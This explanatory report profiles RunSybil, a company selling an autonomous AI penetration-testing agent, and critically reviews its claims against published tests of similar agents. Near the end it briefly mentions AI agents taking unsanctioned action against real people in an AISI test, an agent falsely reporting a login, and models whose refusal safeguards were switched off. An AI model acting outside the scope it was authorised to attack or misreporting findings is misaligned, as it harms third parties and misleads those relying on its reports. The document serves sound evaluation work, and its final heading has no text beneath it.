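# RunSybil and its autonomous penetration-testing agent

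## The company, its founders and its funding

RunSybil is a San Francisco computer-security company that sells an AI agent called Sybil. With customers' permission, Sybil breaks into their software so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. This work is known as offensive security, which means finding weaknesses by attacking systems rather than guarding or monitoring them. Ari Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI researcher, and Vlad Ionescu, who had led in-house hacking teams at Meta, founded the company in 2023. In March 2026, they announced $40 million in venture capital.

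### Hiring someone to break in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Suppose an online shop shows each customer's invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number and never checks who is requesting it. Anyone can then read a stranger's invoice by changing the number. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a short script that tries every invoice number and saves the results.

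A penetration test is the usual way to look for such flaws by attack. A company hires outside specialists and authorises them to try to break into an agreed set of systems. The testers prove the flaws they find by exploiting them, and give the company's engineers a report. Large companies may also keep a red team, a group that imitates real attackers against its own organisation. Many also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay any outside researcher who reports a vulnerability.

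Most companies commission a penetration test only once or twice a year because human experts do the work, which is slow and expensive, according to SiliconANGLE's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (2026). In *Introducing Tenzai* (2025), Chandna, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, blames limited budgets and technology, and describes a worldwide shortage of qualified people. He adds that organisations typically spend three to five dollars on services for every dollar on software.

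Regulation is probably another reason companies test once a year. Veria Labs, a startup that also builds AI penetration testers, notes in its launch post on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator that PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, requires a test every year. A firm that tests mainly to satisfy an auditor has little reason to test more often. Meanwhile, a team that releases new code twice every working day puts out around 500 versions between annual tests.

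Bug bounties run all year, but the researchers choose their own targets, and SiliconANGLE describes them as favoring easy bugs and quick payouts over a thorough look at the whole system.

Nearly all of this comes from people who sell or finance a replacement for human testers, or from articles about them, so "once or twice a year" is best read as the sellers' estimate. Their reasoning is hard to dispute, though. Skilled testers are scarce and expensive, and hardly anyone could afford to employ them every day.

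### From GPT-2 to RunSybil

Herbert-Voss (Ariel on academic papers, Ari in the press) grew up in a mostly Mormon community in Utah. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* that Herbert-Voss got into the online hacker scene in middle and high school, then backed away after friends "started getting arrested". Herbert-Voss later began a doctorate at Harvard on machine learning and making algorithms more efficient, but never finished it.

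The interruption was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by present standards, but it could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only the smallest version at first, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Herbert-Voss told Goldman that GPT-2 "changes everything about the economics" of running a cyber campaign.

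Herbert-Voss sent a couple of hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy. Goldman does not describe what the demonstrations did. Altman and Clark both said they were worried about misuse and asked Herbert-Voss to come and do security research.

Herbert-Voss joined OpenAI in 2019, as its "first security hire" according to the headline of Goldman's article, or its "first security research hire" according to the text. The second description is safer, because a company can employ people to protect its own computers long before it employs anyone to study how criminals might use its product.

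Several papers record what the work involved. The earliest, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), is OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2. Its November 2019 version lists fifteen authors in descending order of contribution, with Herbert-Voss fifth and still affiliated with Harvard. The report sorts possible abusers into three tiers, from curious amateurs to state-sponsored groups. OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but no one who had started writing code. Solaiman and colleagues warned, however, that they could not see what the most skilled groups were doing.

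GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model and lists Herbert-Voss among its 31 authors. According to its contributions section, Herbert-Voss "conducted the threat analysis of malicious use", with advice from Clark.

Herbert-Voss is also one of 58 people credited on *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. The author list gives no roles, so it confirms only that Herbert-Voss took part.

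TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026) summarizes an interview with Herbert-Voss, whom it calls a "core researcher on GPT-3 and Codex". This overstates Herbert-Voss's role on GPT-3, which was to work out how people might abuse the model, not to build it.

The project closest to hacking was an attack on GPT-2. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried to make the model reproduce passages it had memorised from its training text. Herbert-Voss helped propose the question and define what the imagined attacker could do. With two colleagues, Herbert-Voss also wrote the code that generated candidate passages and checked whether GPT-2 had memorised them.

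According to TBPN Digest, Herbert-Voss also built the first system for monitoring OpenAI's API, through which customers send requests to its models. The system was meant to check whether customers followed the terms of service.

TBPN Digest reports that Herbert-Voss spent three years at OpenAI, which fits Goldman's account. Herbert-Voss told Goldman that by 2022 it was becoming apparent how fast offensive capabilities could grow once malicious people also had powerful language models. Herbert-Voss left OpenAI because of that worry and started RunSybil, at first as a research project.

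Much less has been published about co-founder Ionescu. Goldman writes that Ionescu previously led offensive-security red teams at Meta. TBPN Digest makes the larger, second-hand claim that Ionescu built Meta's red team. Ionescu is now RunSybil's chief technology officer, and a speaker biography at the hacker conference Summercon describes the work there as "building AI hackbots and hackbot accessories".

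The founders present themselves as an unusual pair who know both how to build advanced AI and how to break into complicated software. Their careers support this reasonably well, with the AI experience coming mostly from Herbert-Voss and the hacking experience mostly from Ionescu. RunSybil's profile on the recruitment site Built In describes the company's mission as automating "hacker intuition" and includes a promise to put Dixie Flatline on every security team, a reference to the dead hacker in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* whose mind survives as a recording.

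### The $40 million round

On 18 March 2026, RunSybil announced a funding round led by Khosla Ventures. The other investors included S32, Conviction, Elad Gil and the Anthology Fund, which the AI company Anthropic runs with Menlo Ventures. Several people invested their own money, including Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Amit Agarwal, president of the monitoring company Datadog, and Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind. RunSybil did not disclose its valuation.

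Some of these backers have other interests in the same business. Anthropic has its own security product, Claude Code Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code before a company deploys the software. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, named Arora's company to Goldman as a possible future entrant to RunSybil's market. There is also an older link to Anthropic, which Clark co-founded after receiving the hacking demonstrations in 2019 and later advising on the GPT-3 threat analysis.

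Sources differ on the stage of the round. A seed round is normally a startup's first substantial outside money, and a Series A follows, usually once there is a product to show. Neither Goldman nor SiliconANGLE names a stage. Menlo Ventures lists "Series A" on its page about the company, while the jobs board of Khosla Ventures, the lead investor, lists "Seed". The Khosla entry also lists a staff of one to ten, so it may be out of date, though that is a guess. Simplify, a job site, lists "Early VC", and in September 2026 it still showed a single round and $40 million in total.

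RunSybil raised $40 million, which is a lot of money for a very small company. Built In lists 13 employees, so the funding comes to about $3 million each. RunSybil said it would spend the money on research and development, sales and hiring, and Bowden (2026), in *Enterprise Security Platform RunSybil Raises $40M in Funding*, reported openings in engineering, research and customer-facing work. Simplify lists nine open jobs but estimates that headcount fell by 12% over six months, which is one or two people at a company this size.

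RunSybil names five customers, all of them young technology companies:

- Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool
- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents
- Turbopuffer, a search database
- Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses
- Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer

RunSybil also claims several major financial institutions and Fortune 500 companies as customers but declines to name them. Ionescu told Goldman that customers had found critical vulnerabilities that traditional methods had missed. Neither Goldman's article nor SiliconANGLE's quotes a customer confirming this.

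RunSybil's unnamed customers matter more to its business plan than its named ones. TBPN Digest reports that the company now targets large enterprises with decades-old code and many systems exposed to attack, and that some big customers have asked it to replace their bug bounties entirely. Herbert-Voss doubts that small firms will pay. He expects a ten-person startup that spends $20 to $200 a month on an AI tool to balk at paying extra to secure what it builds with the tool.

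Big companies have the budget and must satisfy auditors, but they are slow to adopt new tools, partly because their security staff fear being replaced. According to TBPN Digest, RunSybil's answer is to send engineers to work alongside the customer and win people over. That will cost money and may explain some of the hiring.

### Competitors

Khosla told Goldman that this part of the offensive-security market had little competition, and that "nobody's really knowledgeable about it except individuals like" Herbert-Voss. He had just backed RunSybil and could be expected to say this, but his description of the market in March 2026 was wrong.

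Four months earlier, Greylock had announced that it was leading a $75 million seed round in the startup Tenzai, nearly twice the size of RunSybil's. Chandna describes Tenzai's product as a penetration-testing platform whose agents hack into enterprise software, exploit the vulnerabilities they find and fix them. Chandna also reported early deployments in finance, healthcare and technology. Four of Tenzai's five founders had already built and sold the security company Guardicore. XBOW, another startup with an autonomous penetration tester, had also raised venture capital by then.

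Khosla may have meant something narrower. RunSybil does black-box testing, in which a running system is tested from outside without access to its source code. Some of the best-known AI security products start from the code instead, including Claude Code Security and a product from OpenAI, Herbert-Voss's former employer. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presented that product as an AI security researcher in October 2025, and OpenAI built it into its coding product as Codex Security on 6 March 2026, twelve days before RunSybil's announcement. The narrower reading excludes these two products, but it gives much less reason to exclude Tenzai, whose business Chandna describes as penetration testing.

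Herbert-Voss also claims that RunSybil is the first to offer "comprehensive black-box testing using AI to reason like a security researcher". The claim depends heavily on what "comprehensive" means, and RunSybil's announcement included no comparison with a rival to test it.

More companies have since entered the field. In June 2026, Lazarus (2026) reported on a startup named simply A, which had raised $37 million for an AI-powered attacker and already had customers in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. According to Simplify, the security companies Synack and Aikido have also launched continuous AI penetration testing.

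In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a few approved customers would get it at first, because of concern about misuse.

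## What RunSybil says Sybil does

Sybil is a team of agents that divide the work of a penetration test. Cankurt's *RunSybil*, an August 2026 entry in a catalogue of security tools, is the most detailed outside description and lists a Discovery Agent, a Login Agent and an Attack Agent. Like nearly everyone else who has written about the product, Cankurt worked mostly from the company's own materials.

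### A test from start to finish

The Discovery Agent begins by mapping the system. It looks for endpoints, the addresses where a program accepts requests, such as the one that returns a customer's invoice. Big companies lose track of endpoints. For example, a team may replace an old mobile app but leave its server running for years. According to the product directory CyberSecTools, Sybil searches cloud environments and third-party services for these forgotten endpoints and lists what it finds in one inventory.

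Herbert-Voss counts this as an advantage over older methods. In a statement that Bowden quotes, he complains that "traditional security testing only looks at what you tell them to test". But there is a good reason for that restriction. A forgotten server may belong to a supplier, and attacking it without the supplier's permission is illegal in many countries, so someone still has to decide which of the systems Sybil finds it may attack.

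Other agents log in and explore, since much of what is worth stealing is behind a login page. The Attack Agent then tries to exploit whatever looks weak. Cankurt mentions cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a web page that runs in other visitors' browsers. An agent could prove such a flaw exists by planting a harmless script and checking whether a browser runs it.

Older scanners also probe running systems, but they mostly follow preset scripts. *The Growth of Vulnerability Management* (VanTyler, 2026), which favours the rival product XBOW, gives the example of an unusual login page, where a standard tool generally stops but an agent can work out what is blocking it and try something else.

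Several agents check each finding before the customer sees it, according to API Evangelist's *Runsybil*, a profile from October 2026. The method matters because a model that produced a false finding may well approve it on a second look. The internet company Cloudflare, writing about its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, recommends using one model to discover flaws and an entirely different one to validate them. RunSybil has not said whether Sybil uses different models for these two steps.

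The customer then gets a report. According to CyberSecTools, findings are ranked by severity and come with the reasoning behind each, advice on repairs and a search for related flaws elsewhere in the system. After a repair, the customer can rerun the attack as often as it likes. MindFort, a competitor that publishes a comparison of the two products, says Sybil also writes repairs itself and submits them as pull requests, which are proposed code changes for engineers to accept or reject. This is probably accurate, because a competitor has little reason to invent features for RunSybil.

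SiliconANGLE adds that the agents learn from each encounter with a system and become more capable over time. This could mean that RunSybil retrains its models on past tests, or that the agents keep notes about each customer's software and reread them next time, which is much easier to build. Cankurt says the agents learn about the target as they go, which fits the second reading better.

### Running software and source code

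RunSybil's main technical argument is that some flaws are visible only when the software is running. Herbert-Voss compares reading code to studying dinosaur bones. In TBPN Digest's summary, bones reveal the animal's structure but not its muscles, feathers or behavior.

The online shop whose invoices anyone can read by changing a number in the address might run on three programs, each written by a different team. One receives the request, another confirms that the visitor has logged in, and the last fetches the invoice. Each team assumes that another team's program checks whether the invoice belongs to the visitor. A scanner that searches the code for known dangerous patterns may find nothing, because the mistake is a missing check. A tester with two accounts can find it in a minute by logging in as one customer and requesting the other's invoice.

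Finding flaws of this kind is a large part of what RunSybil sells. CyberSecTools lists cross-tenant access, in which one customer of a shared system reaches another's data, and privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. It also lists cloud infrastructure flaws that may not appear in an application's source code, such as overly broad permissions and passwords exposed in the systems that build and release software.

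Cankurt points out that Sybil, which tests from outside, cannot assess dormant code, risks in the third-party libraries used in a build, or any path it fails to discover. For example, a refund function with a serious flaw might run only for accounts more than ten years old. If Sybil's test accounts were new, the function would never run during testing, but an engineer reading the code would see the flaw.

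The two methods therefore work best together, and RunSybil seems to have accepted this. In March 2026 it advertised that Sybil found critical flaws "without ever seeing a line of code". By October, both API Evangelist and MindFort listed optional white-box testing, in which the tester sees the source code. The change is sensible because a company that owns the software has no reason to test without the code, even though a criminal usually has to work that way. However, it makes RunSybil harder to distinguish from the code-reading products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

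### Testing every release

Lazarus reports that a mock attack used to cost about $30,000, take two weeks and show a company what its defences had looked like six months earlier. At that price, a team that releases 500 versions a year would pay $15 million to have people test each one.

RunSybil connects Sybil to GitHub and GitLab, where many programmers store their code. According to API Evangelist, each batch of new code triggers a test focused on the changes. According to *RunSybil* in the software directory Toolradar, the resulting report includes only flaws that are new or newly exploitable.

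"Newly exploitable" covers flaws that were harmless until something else changed. An internal page with no password is a small problem while only employees can reach it, but it becomes a serious one if a new release accidentally opens it to the internet. If that release came soon after an annual test, the page could stay open for most of a year until the next one.

Frequent testing finds flaws sooner only if they are of a kind Sybil can recognise, and repeated runs will probably not reveal the others. Aiming each test at what has changed also requires judging what the change affects, which programmers often get wrong. CyberSecTools says customers can rerun the whole attack, which should catch some of what the narrower tests miss.

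Constantly attacking working software also carries risks, because an agent that tests whether it can delete another user's records may delete them. Cankurt advises buyers to begin with one high-risk application and a separate test environment, give Sybil an account for each type of user, and write down which actions and data are off limits. They should schedule recurring tests only once they understand what Sybil touches and how it cleans up afterwards. They also need someone to deal with the findings, since faster testing otherwise only adds to the list of unfixed flaws.

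### The financial-platform example

RunSybil has published an example, which Cankurt retells, of Sybil testing a financial platform. Sybil exploited a lower-severity flaw and used the access it gained to probe hidden endpoints. One of these had a second flaw that exposed every customer record in response to a single unauthenticated request (one that requires no login).

Security teams usually have more reported flaws than time, so they fix the worst first. A scanner that found the first flaw here would have ranked it low, and the team could reasonably have left it unfixed for months. Sybil followed it to see where it led. Testers call this chaining, and it is one of the main things a skilled person does that a scanner does not.

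The second flaw was apparently dangerous on its own. If the request needed no login, anyone who knew the address could have sent it, and the first, minor flaw mattered mainly because it helped Sybil find that address. Fixing only the minor flaw would have hidden the address again but left the customer records exposed.

This makes the example weaker support for black-box testing than it first appears. An endpoint hidden from outsiders is often visible in the source code. A reviewer with the code could have listed every endpoint and checked which ones required a login, without needing the first flaw. A particular code-analysis tool might still have missed the problem.

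Cankurt does not name the platform or say how long the attack took, whether a person helped, or whether earlier testers had examined the same system. The example is also a success that RunSybil chose to publish. It shows the kind of attack the company wants Sybil to carry out, but not how often Sybil succeeds.

### The claim of 90% fewer false positives

RunSybil claims that Sybil produces 90% fewer false positives (reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real) than standard security scanners. The figure also appears in *Runsybil*, the company's entry on the jobs board of its lead investor, Khosla Ventures. Cankurt gives it as "over 90%", attributes it to early customers, and notes that it is not an independent benchmark.

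As a hypothetical example, suppose a scanner reports 200 problems, of which 50 are real and 150 are false, so 25% of its reports are real. Cutting the false positives by 90% leaves 15. If the tool still finds the 50 real flaws, about 77% of its reports are real. If an engineer needs an hour to dismiss each false report, the team saves 135 hours.

But the claim covers only false positives, and a tool can reduce those by reporting fewer flaws overall, including real ones. The last row of the table shows a tool that reports a flaw only when its confidence is very high.

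| Tool (invented numbers) | Real flaws reported | False positives | Share of reports that are real | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 50 | 150 | 25% | 50 |
| New tool, equally good at finding flaws | 50 | 15 | 77% | 50 |
| New tool, more cautious | 20 | 15 | 57% | 80 |

Both new tools could truthfully advertise 90% fewer false positives, but that figure doesn't count missed flaws. Even a tool that never reported anything would cut false positives by 100%. The cautious tool misses 30 real flaws that the old scanner found, and its owner may feel safer because the reports are shorter.

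Sybil probably raises fewer false alarms than a scanner because it tries to exploit each flaw before reporting it, and a working exploit is strong evidence that the flaw is real. But this rule could also make it miss more real flaws. Some are hard to exploit safely or need a rare combination of events, and a system that reports only flaws it has exploited will leave those out.

The figure also depends on the scanner. A 90% cut leaves 100 false positives if the scanner produced 1,000, but only one if it produced 10. RunSybil has not said which scanners its customers used, how they configured them, or how many customers the figure comes from.

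MindFort advertises a false-positive rate below 1% for its own product. This sounds far better than the 23% in the invented example, but MindFort gives no baseline or method either. Its figure also appears to be a share of all reports, while RunSybil's is a reduction from an unknown starting point.

### Autonomy, earlier testers and being first

Goldman writes that Sybil finds, exploits and documents vulnerabilities "without humans in the loop". This is believable if it refers only to the time between the start of a test and the report. People still set the limits, supply the test accounts and decide what to do about the findings. The engineers RunSybil sends to work with large customers could also steer tests or remove bad reports, and RunSybil has published nothing on how often its staff step in.

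RunSybil's claim to find what others missed is stronger in SiliconANGLE than in Ionescu's remark to Goldman. SiliconANGLE writes that customers report critical flaws that bug bounty hunters and penetration testers had "repeatedly missed". This is probably true, but almost any competent new tester would find flaws that earlier testers had missed, because people overlook things and software changes between tests. To learn whether Sybil is better than people, a customer would have to have both test the same system for the same period and count what each missed.

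Herbert-Voss offers somewhat better evidence in the interview that TBPN Digest summarizes. He says RunSybil has repeatedly found decade-old vulnerabilities in authentication, the process of establishing who a user is, and that these earned good bug bounty payments. Every earlier tester had a chance to find flaws that old, and an organisation that pays a bounty has normally confirmed that the flaw is real. But TBPN Digest names no bounty programme and gives no count, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

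RunSybil's claim to be first is its weakest, and Tenzai and XBOW already counted against it. Strix, free software that was available by December 2025, also uses teams of AI agents to test applications and prove vulnerabilities with working exploits. Cankurt's *The Rise of AI Pentesting Agents* counted more than 39 open-source penetration-testing agents in 2026. Some may be newer than Herbert-Voss's statement, but RunSybil was clearly not alone in having an AI agent attack running software.

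### What RunSybil has not published

RunSybil does not publicly name the language models that Sybil uses. Buyers would want to know because a change of model could suddenly make the product much better or worse. Knowing the models would also help them judge how much of Sybil's skill comes from RunSybil's own work and how much from models that its competitors can also pay to use.

Sybil has no public prices, and anyone interested has to arrange a demonstration. Its cost therefore can't be compared with MindFort's plans, which start at $499 a month, or with a $30,000 test by people. MindFort lists RunSybil as delivering its first results in minutes, compared with hours for MindFort's own product, but RunSybil has not published how long a full test takes.

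RunSybil has not reported how many known flaws Sybil misses, how often it damages the system it is testing, or how often it finishes a test without finding a flaw. In August 2026, Toolradar found only nine reviews on two public sites. They averaged 4.2, but nine reviews are too few to tell us much. No independent group has published a test of Sybil.

Cankurt advises buyers to measure confirmed findings, missed flaws and disruption on their own systems. A customer could do this fairly cheaply by planting 20 known flaws in a copy of its software, letting Sybil attack the copy, and counting how many of the 20 it reports.

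## How comparable agents perform in tests

Without an independent test of Sybil, the best guide to its abilities is the performance of similar agents. The most detailed results come from models that AI companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. These results are still useful because they show how much a score depends on the testing method.

### Ten professionals and a university network

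The study that comes closest to a fair comparison of people and agents is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tested both on a large research university's computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for ways in. The AI agents used the same kind of virtual computer as the professionals, and both had a student-level account.

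The researchers built their own agent, ARTEMIS, which resembles descriptions of Sybil. A supervisor model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other alternated among five models for the supervisor and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the hands-on work.

A flaw earned points for how hard it was to find, how hard it was to exploit and how serious it was (from 8 for critical down to 1 for informative). For example, some server-management devices still accepted the manufacturer's default password. Finding this flaw was worth 3 points, exploiting it 3 and its critical severity 8, for a total of 14. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploit points instead of gaining them, so this one would have been worth 10.4.

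| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | not reported |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | about $60 |
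| CyAgent (a simpler research agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | not reported |

One version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and cost about as much per hour as an average American penetration tester earns. A cheaper version cost $18 an hour and came seventh. Over ten hours at these rates, a valid finding cost about $66 from the stronger version, $30 from the cheaper one and $46 from the best professional. But consultancies charge clients more than they pay their staff, so a customer would probably still have saved money with either version.

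The human testers were much more reliable than ARTEMIS. The ten professionals filed 71 reports, of which one was false and one a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS filed 22, of which six were false and one a duplicate. In one case ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the status code "200 OK" and reported a successful login, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS made these mistakes even though it checks findings before reporting them, so the checks RunSybil advertises do not guarantee a low false-positive rate.

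ARTEMIS also missed a vulnerability that eight of the ten professionals found. They could take over a Windows computer through TinyPilot, a device that shows a machine's screen on a web page and passes on clicks and keystrokes. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. Its reliance on text commands helped with one old server. Modern browsers would not load the server's page, so the professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

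When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could carry out the attacks but had trouble noticing where to try them. This is a serious weakness in a penetration tester, because customers need it to find flaws they don't already know about.

Scores also depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although the same underlying models carried it out in ARTEMIS. So even if RunSybil named its models, outsiders could not tell from the names how well Sybil performs.

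The university's staff knew about the contest and let through actions they would normally have blocked, which made it easier than a real attack in that respect. It was also shorter than most penetration tests, which usually last one or two weeks. With only ten people and one network, the exact ranking could easily have been different. ARTEMIS would have come third if the ranking had been based only on the number of valid findings.

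### What Amazon's three scores measure

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a rival to Sybil called AWS Security Agent. In *Inside AWS Security Agent* (2026), AWS published the agent's results on CVE Bench, a public collection of web applications containing 40 critical vulnerabilities from the US government's database of known flaws. The agent exploited 37 (92.5%), 32 (80%) or 26 (65%) of the vulnerabilities, depending on the setup.

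The agent got its highest score, 92.5%, with instructions written for a hacking contest and an automatic grader it could use after every step to check whether its attack had worked. The grader helps most with blind attacks, in which the target gives no visible sign of success. For instance, an agent might make a server send a message to another machine but see only a blank page in reply. Without the grader, it may abandon an attack that has already succeeded. The agent found five fewer flaws when it had neither the instructions nor the grader. Real systems have no grader, so the 92.5% is weak evidence of how well the agent would perform for a customer.

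AWS then noticed that the model sometimes used memorised answers. In one run it identified a plug-in for the website software WordPress, produced the catalogue number of its known flaw from memory and began checking whether the attack would work. So AWS repeated the test with a model whose training data ended before CVE Bench was released, and the score fell to 65%.

This last drop is hard to interpret. The older model may have been worse at hacking, in which case memory explains less than 15 percentage points. But memory may also have inflated the 65%. The plug-in's flaw has a catalogue number from 2023, and CVE Bench dates from 2025, so a model could have read about the flaw without seeing the benchmark.

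OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A RunSybil customer's code is more like the rebuilt version, since nobody has published a list of its flaws.

CVE Bench also doesn't measure false positives, because it credits the agent for successful attacks but doesn't penalize it for falsely claiming success. AWS says customers normally give AWS Security Agent their source code and documentation, so even a perfect test of it would be a limited guide to how a black-box tester performs.

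### XBOW on the leaderboard

XBOW avoided the problem of remembered answers by testing its agent on real companies' systems. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, ranks researchers by the number and severity of the vulnerabilities they report. According to TechSpot, XBOW's agent reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025, with a score nearly 25% above the closest human's. XBOW (2025) reports that the agent also led the global ranking by August.

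This is good evidence that an agent can find real flaws from outside. The targets were live systems, and their owners judged the reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcome of nearly 1,060 submissions:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" (usually meaning no action needed) | 209 |
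| Not applicable | 36 |

About 41% of the reports had led to a fix or an acknowledgement. The duplicates were probably real flaws that someone else had reported first, and XBOW says many of the "informative" reports concerned types of flaw that a programme's rules excluded. So the share of reports describing something real was higher than 41%, by an unknown amount. XBOW's statement in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" contradicts its own figures.

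The bigger problem is that a leaderboard rewards volume. Suppose a person spends a month on one bank and finds eight of its ten serious flaws, while an agent tries 1,000 companies and finds one flaw at each of 100. The agent would rank far higher, but the bank would be much better served by the person. XBOW could choose its targets and built a system to pick the most promising ones, whereas RunSybil has to test whatever the customer owns.

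The ranking also leaves out the cost, the flaws XBOW missed and any false findings that its staff removed. XBOW staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW also ran automatic checks, such as using a browser to confirm that planted code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW recommends fixed tests like this one. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he warns people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW says a language model did some of the checking.

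### Results from 2026

Since then, models have become far better at hacking. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises set by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the same model completed it in six of ten by May 2026.

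AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, rating each task by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

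Those ranges had planted weaknesses and no defenders. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in part of a common browser. It solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite". It solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium, so experts are not very good at predicting which flaws an agent will find.

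AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no planted way in. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate network sections for office staff, administrators and researchers. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account, and has to gain control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

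The models had some help. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords and had no people watching for intruders. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and skip a stage of the attack. Still, they had to work out the rest of the route themselves and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

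If RunSybil keeps its models up to date, Sybil today is probably much better than ARTEMIS was in 2025. But AISI had turned off the safeguards that make models refuse some hacking requests, and RunSybil may not be able to do the same. Zero Energy also differs from a penetration test because an attacker needs only one way in, while a penetration tester's customer wants a list of all of them. A model could break in on all 12 attempts by the same route without reporting 30 other flaws.

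### A test that would settle Sybil's performance

The university study is a good model for testing Sybil. An independent group would take a copy of a large company's private software, plant flaws in it, and give Sybil, several professionals and an ordinary scanner the same amount of time to attack it. RunSybil's staff could not intervene. Judges would assess every report without knowing where it came from, and count the missed flaws and false positives.

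Twenty planted flaws would be enough for a single customer but are too few for this purpose. If Sybil found 16 of them, its true success rate on similar flaws could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it found 80 of 100, the range would narrow to 71% to 87%. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the judges should check how many of the natural flaws that the professionals found were also found by Sybil.

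The group should run Sybil several times, since AWS warns that an agent's findings vary from one run to the next. It should also test a simple, free agent that uses the same model as Sybil. If that agent did as well, customers would be paying RunSybil for something they could get from the model's developer.

Finally, the group should record any damage and every attempt to reach a system outside the agreed limits, because AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Hiring ten professionals at the rate Lin and colleagues paid would cost $20,000, a small expense for a company that has raised $40 million.

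## Whether such tools help defenders or attackers

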